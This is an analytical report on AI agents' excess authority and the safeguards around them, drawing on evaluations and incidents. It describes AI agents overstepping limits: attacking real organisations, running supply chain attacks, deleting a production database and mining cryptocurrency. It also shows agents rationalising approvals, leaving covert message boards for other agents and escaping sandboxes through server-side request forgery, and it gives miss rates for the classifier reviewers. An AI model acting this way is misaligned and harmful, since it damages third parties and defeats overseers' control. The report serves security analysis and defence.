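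The privilege labels alone cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%, but much of the benefit came from how Yang and colleagues define such a choice. Their definition excludes cases where an agent tries all three standard tools once, gets three errors and then calls the administrator's tool, even though a retry would have worked and the agent didn't need the extra authority. With labels alone, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, while the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

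The labels and the instruction together did more to keep agents away from the powerful tools. Each pair in the table compares the default prompt with the labels and instruction combined.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed with standard tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
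| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Claude's low rates came with a low completion rate of only 19.9% of scenarios by any means under the default prompt, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Many deployers would prefer a reported failure to an administrator override, but others would be tempted to switch to a model that completes more tasks.

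These experiments are simulations in which the tools return prepared messages and don't affect any real database. A real agent may also have hundreds of tools with no exact substitutes. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the rates, because each model faced the same scenarios with the tools in the same order. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement outside the model but cannot replace it. A model can ignore a label, and an attacker who can edit tool descriptions can falsify one.

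### Tests with a hostile attacker

The tool-choice studies don't include attacks on the agent. Goel's injection scenario does, but the attacker doesn't study the filter and rewrite the text until it gets through. Real attackers can do that, so a defence's success against prepared text may poorly predict how well it would work against them.

A test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, came closer to simulating such an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts studied how ChatGPT Agent works and then attacked the released product. They found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections. But when combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, the flaws could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could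 access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time.

The rate applies to one product in 2025, and OpenAI published the account to show how it fixes such problems. But a 50% success rate is high for a defender, because if attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

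The test also complicates Goel's argument that excess authority matters more than software flaws. The attackers needed both, and reviewing only the code or only the agent's permissions would not have revealed the whole problem. How much they could gain still depended on authority, because they could impersonate the user only on sites where the user was logged in.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the developer's comparison of its own models, and a more robust model can still be vulnerable to an expert who has weeks to attack it.

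### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

Agents can also go far beyond their task when nobody is trying to mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found this during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data.

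AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its own systems. It gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

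Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents went out of bounds in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. I would treat these figures as rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

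AISI had granted the agents internet access for one purpose, and they used it for another. This is Goel's capability-intent mismatch without a hostile prompt. The agents did not break out of a sandbox, so these runs differ from container escape tests, in which the agent has to do so. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

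The developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising", with good reason, that agents with an open network and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agents in those runs wrongly believed that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. But other agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve it as intended. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this kind or severity, and that it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against it.

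AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on whether the agents knew their targets were real. An agent that thinks the whole internet is part of the exercise may need a different remedy from one that knowingly deceives a stranger. Network limits would have helped in both cases, and AISI has since started building them into its cyber ranges.

### The September simulation

In September, AISI tested for similar behaviour in a simulation, where an attack could not reach any live system. It again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, tampering with software that was outside the scope of the task and that other people would go on to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI also reports in its own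 summary that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's previous models.

AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Vague instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The word "occasionally" is too imprecise to show how much the clearer wording helped.

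Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a good sign in a model, but it only protects people if a person or program can refuse.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely because nothing is at stake, or act more cautiously because it suspects a test. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

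### From test settings to deployments

OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, also says that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

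Both sets of results can be right because the tests differ. A model may keep to a clearly marked target in one environment and attack outsiders in another. But a deployer can't tell which model is safer just by looking up a rate, because the rate describes a model together with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and all three will be different in the deployer's own system.

OpenAI has also reported a preliminary finding that its production harness and system prompt cut compromises of out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline. If this holds, tests of a bare model could greatly overstate the danger from the finished product. But the figure is relative, so the remaining risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline were the 29.2% from AISI's simulation, a separate test, up to about 0.3% of runs would still end in a compromise. A company that runs an agent thousands of times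 a day would see such compromises routinely. The result also depends on deployers keeping OpenAI's harness and prompt, and many build their own.

Tests with the safeguards off are still useful to a deployer because they show what the model might do if a safeguard failed, and therefore what its environment has to withstand. They are much less useful for predicting how often an ordinary coding agent will cause trouble, because most coding agents aren't trying to break into a network. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. An office agent with a failing build and a deadline may face a mild version of that pressure, but none of these tests measured it.

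A later AISI test shows that a configuration error can also give agents authority that nobody meant to grant. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Taking over the network was their assigned goal, so they did not exceed their scope. But a misconfigured router let the two Astra models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to compromise the outer machines first. A list of the agents' authority based on the design documents would have missed that access, as would Goel's analysis, which assumes that the infrastructure works as designed.

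The models ran with their safeguards off, and no security team was there to respond. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

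## Measurements of permissions and approvals in deployed agents

The harm an agent can do in deployment depends on the authority it holds, which tests like AISI's do not measure. Parkinson and colleagues argue that least privilege is rare in practice, citing two figures: 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged, and cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, and they describe build pipelines and cloud accounts, where people now also run agents, rather than the agents themselves.

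### GitHub workflows and cloud accounts

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, studied 447,238 workflows, the files that define automated pipelines on GitHub. GitHub gives each workflow a temporary token for its repository. At the time, this token had read and write access by default, and developers could restrict it by adding a permissions field to the workflow. Only 900 workflows had this field, and Koishybayev and colleagues counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

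The researchers did not check what access each workflow needed, and many probably needed write access. They found repositories by looking for activity by GitHub's workflow bot, so the sample leans towards pipelines that change something. They may also have missed some restrictions. GitHub (2021) had introduced a setting that makes the token read-only for a whole repository or organisation, and workflow files do not show whether it is on. The 99.8% figure is good evidence that developers keep defaults, but it does not show that nearly every workflow had more authority than it needed.

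Developers also had little time to react, because GitHub introduced these controls in April 2021 and the sample covers activity only up to July. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only the default for new organisations and repositories but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). When it released a tool that recommends minimum permissions that June, GitHub said a significant number of workflows still had full write access without needing it (GitHub, 2023). The problem therefore persisted after the default changed, but the 99.8% figure dates from 2021 and is not a current rate.

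The cloud figure comes from a Microsoft blog post (2023) summarising the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Microsoft, which sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions, based the report on more than 500 risk assessments.

The major cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions, and Microsoft found that more than half of all identities (the accounts of people and programs) had access to everything. An administrator who held all 40,000 permissions and used 400 would count as using 1%, so a low usage percentage partly reflects how many permissions exist. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days. Some were probably abandoned, but others may exist for rare events such as restoring a backup.

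Accounts that belong to programs, the closest match to an agent's account, used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put overall use at 2% of 51,000 permissions. Rounding could account for much of the increase from the earlier figure of 1%.

Even with these caveats, companies clearly grant many permissions that go unused. An unused permission matters more when an agent holds it, because an agent, unlike a fixed backup script, might use it to delete a database.

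### How AuthorityLens measures authority

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the authority of three coding agents, using 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Its method starts from outcomes because settings can be misleading. For example, an agent that may not change a file with its editor may still be able to change it with a shell command.

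The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they asked which principals could bring it about together. A principal is a participant that holds authority, such as the user, the agent or a second model that reviews the agent's requests.

A group of principals is a minimal sufficient coalition if it can bring about the outcome but could not if any member left. Suppose a bank wants to compensate a client. If a case handler can make the payment directly, the case handler is a coalition of one. If the case handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the coalition has two members. If nobody has access to payments, there is no coalition and the bank cannot pay.

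An outcome may have several coalitions, because there may be several ways to achieve it. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, and let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest one that includes principal p. Chen and colleagues then calculate three measures for each configuration:

- **System authority** is the share of outcomes that the configuration makes possible: v = (number of outcomes with at least one coalition) / 599.
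- **Authority separation** is the average of m(x) over the possible outcomes. A value of 1 means that one principal can always act alone.
- **Principal authority** is a(p) = (1/599) × Σ 1/d(p, x). A principal earns 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, and 0 if it belongs to no coalition for that outcome.

When Codex runs in the mode that asks for approval, the agent can achieve 318 of 599 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's consent, and the other two are impossible. System authority is 597/599 = 0.997, and authority separation is (318 + 2 × 279)/597 = 1.467. The agent's score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764, and the user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233. The scores don't have to add up to 1 because they measure what each principal can do, not shares of a fixed total.

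### What the agents' settings change

The table shows how many of the 599 outcomes are possible in some of the configurations, and how many the agent can achieve without the user or a reviewer.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, planning mode | 537 | 537 |
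| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, planning mode | 76 | 69 |

Full access in Codex mainly removes the need for human approval. It makes only two more outcomes possible, but it raises the share of outcomes that the agent can achieve alone from 53% to 100%. Gemini's Yolo mode has much the same effect.

The planning modes in OpenCode and Gemini have similar names but very different effects. OpenCode's mode blocks the agent's file editor but leaves it the shell and lets it delegate work to other agents that have a shell. In effect, it restricts nothing, so teams cannot rely on it to keep an agent from changing files. Gemini's mode removes the shell, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

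Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. A Codex agent can start further agents that inherit its permissions, and each of these also scores 0.764. OpenCode's helper agent for exploring code can achieve all 537 outcomes. An extra agent works as a check only when the outcome cannot happen without its approval. Gemini's optional reviewing model works this way, and it raises authority separation in the default mode from 1.857 to 2.837 without changing which outcomes are possible.

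A reviewer can also be a source of risk. In Codex's automatic mode, a model replaces the user as reviewer, and Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that this model could achieve by itself. Securing such a system therefore requires protecting the reviewer as well as the agent.

Chen and colleagues also found ways for Codex and OpenCode agents to get some commands past the check on individual requests. Codex's sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace, so its agent needed a reviewer's consent for those. OpenCode had no sandbox behind its check, so its agent could delete files outside the workspace without a reviewer's consent. The researchers reported both weaknesses privately in September 2026 and had received no confirmation from the developers when they published.

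These measurements apply to specific versions of the three products. If the researchers missed a route to some outcome, the scores understate the agents' authority. The scores also give every outcome the same weight, however harmful it is.

The most important limitation for judging approval as a safeguard is that a user counts as a full participant even if they approve everything. Chen and colleagues supplied the approval decisions themselves, so the 279 shared outcomes in Codex show where a person could stop the agent but don't measure whether people do.

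### Permission prompts and the 93% figure

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the user the proposed action and asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can tell it not to ask again about certain commands. OpenAI's Codex asks less often because many actions can run inside its sandbox without a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex asks when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, and the user can approve it once or approve that type of action for the session.

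Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic connects this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026. That month, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automatic reviewer as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

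An approval rate cannot show whether users are paying attention. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve those 97. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer, which examines every request it receives, approves around 99%. Users may also refuse a harmless command because they have a better idea, so not every refusal is a security decision.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the proposed design, so the gap is not a reliable measure of attention.

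Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. While the testers worked on a coding task in a prepared environment, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the reviewer missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

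Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the fatigue explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest, which could explain part of it.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a developer whose production database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic review the default. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A real developer could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

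Many users also avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. These may be shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of users have in effect let the agent run any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

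These figures describe deployed agents, unlike the ones for GitHub workflows and cloud accounts. They also show a drawback of prompts that the approval rate doesn't measure. A user who gets tired of prompts may end up less protected than they would have been with a product that had fewer prompts.

### Review by a second model

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. The agent can skip the classifier when it reads files or edits those inside the project folder, where version control makes changes easy to inspect. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

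The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. It also does not receive tool results, so an instruction hidden in a web page does not reach it. A separate filter scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them. But the classifier therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

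A fast filter checks each action and blocks anything suspicious. A slower stage then reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe. In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter and for both stages together.

| Error | Test set | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous action allowed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
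| Data theft allowed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage thus makes the system less safe but much easier to use. The fast filter alone would wrongly refuse eight or nine of every 100 tool calls, and many users would probably switch it off.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

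Later tests produced very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But in another test, on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, it missed 81%, as Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports. The miss rate depends heavily on how obvious the danger is, which deployers cannot control.

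The agent can also try again after the classifier blocks a command. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, as in the study with testers, and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has about a 30% chance of getting at least one through.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injections against Anthropic's agent and OpenAI's Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, the success rate was only 0.09%, so the models themselves were responsible for most of the resistance. Review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Codex may do better in ordinary use, because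 the test left out the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the July runs

OpenAI's version, called Auto-review, has a separate agent review requests that cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, the agent approved 99.1% of these requests, and 99.93% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox, went ahead. These rates imply that only about 8% of actions needed review.

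Claw Times, a website relaying OpenAI's results, reports that Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in synthetic tests. The site also reports that Auto-review refused seven of 720 requests in an internal sample, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a user. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals, so three requests needed a person.

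The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026 ran without Auto-review. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, because breaking into another company's servers is far less ambiguous than acting on a request to clean up a pull request.

But the developer made this assessment itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. In a live run, an agent that was refused could have tried another route, so judging the recorded actions cannot show how the run would have ended. Someone also has to act on a detection. In June, an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to an earlier run of the same evaluation, and they advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

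### The case for asking a person

The evidence against routine approval prompts is strong. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the safety systems may flag milder sessions in one mode than in the other.

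However, users know what they have agreed to, and misjudging this was the classifier's most common mistake. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Goel's high security rating for human approval makes sense for a careful reviewer, but not for someone who has already clicked through dozens of prompts that day.

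Even a poor reviewer can disrupt an attack that needs several approvals. A user with a 13.6% chance of refusing each dangerous request would refuse at least one of five about 52% of the time if the decisions were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because a user who does not read the first request probably will not read the next four.

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover common safe work, rather than teach the reviewer to approve those requests. The same applies to human reviewers. If the sandbox handles routine commands, they can concentrate on the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a production database.

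The reviewer also needs reliable information about the request. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the system issuing credentials write the explanation shown to the reviewer, using facts it holds itself, such as the task and the exact permissions requested. If the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can also control what the reviewer reads.

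## What incident reports show

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test. No attacker had misled them, and they had no reviewer to refuse their tool calls. In its technical report, OpenAI traces how a search for missing files in May grew into an intrusion at another company two months later.

### How OpenAI had set up the test

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own container with a shell, Python and other tools, but no direct internet connection. Because the agents still needed to install software packages, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, and the containers fetched packages from there instead of from public sites.

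This reduced direct contact with the internet, but it also connected agents without internet access to a program that had it. An agent that could get Artifactory to send a request on its behalf would turn Artifactory into a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Security engineers call this kind of weakness server-side request forgery.

Many of the containers also shared an Artifactory credential. It let agents write to the store as well as read from it, so one agent could leave something there for another to find.

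### A message board in the package store

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents and failed, but it left a file behind there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database file reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note asking for it. By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own.

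The agents did not need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential already let them write to the package store. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a list of permitted destinations would not have caught the messages, because the store was on it. A rule that agents may only read from the store could have caught them if the logs recorded each operation and its result.

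On 26 May, agents exploited a request forgery flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens and used it to gain administrator rights with the shared credential.

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
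|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' activity, and an intruder had administrator rights | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known flaws |
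| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |

The July response was a competent repair of a compromised server. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although their colleagues had come across it in June. The agents went back to the same tasks with a rebuilt package store that was still connected to the internet.

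Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store went online. They also started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine running its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead, using previously unknown flaws.

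### The effect on Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and searched for them, although they were supposed to develop exploits themselves. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from first running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

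Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, rather than the intrusion, exposed the agents. The first steps to stop the runs came about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores credentials for its cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

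On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI names impossible tasks as one cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

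In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the intrusion.

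The browser is an example of ambient authority, and the damage it did went beyond a single wrong timestamp. An environment that grants too much authority during training can teach a model that looking for excess authority is rewarded, and the model may then look for it in other environments. Engineers who judge a training sandbox only by what the agent could break inside it would miss this risk.

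### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for similar behaviour and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April.

In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments, had left internet access open. Claude didn't need any new vulnerabilities to get out, and it broke into the organisations through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords.

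The three models involved behaved differently as signs emerged that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that everything was simulated. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
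- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of how the runs began, since Claude was instructed to attack and falsely assured that nothing was real. It is less convincing for the four Opus runs, where the model had enough information to stop. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but draws no firm conclusion, because the three scenarios differed and there was no controlled comparison.

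### A domain token that could delete a database

Agents with ordinary tasks can also cause serious harm. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how his company PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor.

The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens could not be limited to specific operations, so this one could also delete production volumes.

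The deletion took one request and nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The most recent copy stored elsewhere was three months old, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

Railway confirmed in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the agent had used a long-lived, account-wide token that it found on a developer's machine. Railway's software had worked as documented. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website. Railway's chief executive nevertheless told Crane that what had happened to PocketOS shouldn't be possible.

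Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to the API. According to daily.dev's summary of a Railway blog post, the company also recovered the lost data and is improving how customers limit their tokens. A token restricted to domains would have prevented the deletion. The recovery period only makes deletions reversible, but it also covers customers who never restrict their tokens.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, in answer to an angry question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Crane's broader point rests on the fact that the instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user had asked for them, and the agent deleted the volume anyway.

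The sequence resembles the simulations by Yang and colleagues, in which agents hit an error and switched to a more powerful tool. Those agents already had access to the tool, but the PocketOS agent went looking for the credential it needed. An inventory of the tools that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would not have included the domain token.

### ROME and its retelling

Goel's main real-world example is ROME, an agent model developed at Alibaba. He describes it as an enterprise agent that became an insider threat "through inherited credentials and over-broad authority". His source is SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, a commentary by a vice president of the security firm CYE. The developers' own account in *Let It Flow* (2025) supports only part of his reading.

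According to the developers, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from their training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred, and the team found that the firewall's timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let an outsider bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no prompt contained instructions to do either.

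ROME was in training, not at work in an enterprise, and the developers mention no inherited credentials or compromised user account in their description of the incident. The agent did have outbound network access and expensive processors. This fits Goel's broader claim about ambient authority, but not the scenario he applies it to, in which people exploit an agent's company credentials.

The commentary may explain the difference, though only in its general advice to companies, where it says that agents often inherit the permissions of a developer or service account. It also adds details missing from the developers' description, including precise dates in March 2026, access to corporate digital wallets and mining processes disguised under a harmless name. It explains the behaviour as the agent's decision to acquire computing power and capital. The developers report no such reasoning and call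 the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The PocketOS story changed in a similar way. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote in his post that he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and that his customers were already working again from the old backup.

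ROME also illustrates a weakness of checks on tool calls. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* considers whether a list of permitted hosts would have caught the tunnel. It could have if the agent opened the tunnel through a tool that records the destination, but a check that reads only the tool's records would have missed a tunnel opened from within a shell command.

### Content that steers agents and pipelines

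Goel's example of a pull request that steers an agent into an unapproved deployment is hypothetical, and Invariant Labs staged its GitHub demonstration. The Hugging Face intrusion was real and provides evidence about two parts of such an attack, although no hostile author manipulated the agents in that case.

According to OpenAI, one cause of the incident was messages that led other agents away from their goal. Agents that came across the message board found credentials and working techniques there, and some used them. This resembles indirect prompt injection, because text in a shared service changed what the agents reading it did. Unlike a typical injection, the notes offered help with something the agent was already trying to do, so a filter that looks for commands to ignore earlier instructions would have found little. OpenAI now intends to train its models to be more robust to messages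 from unverified channels.

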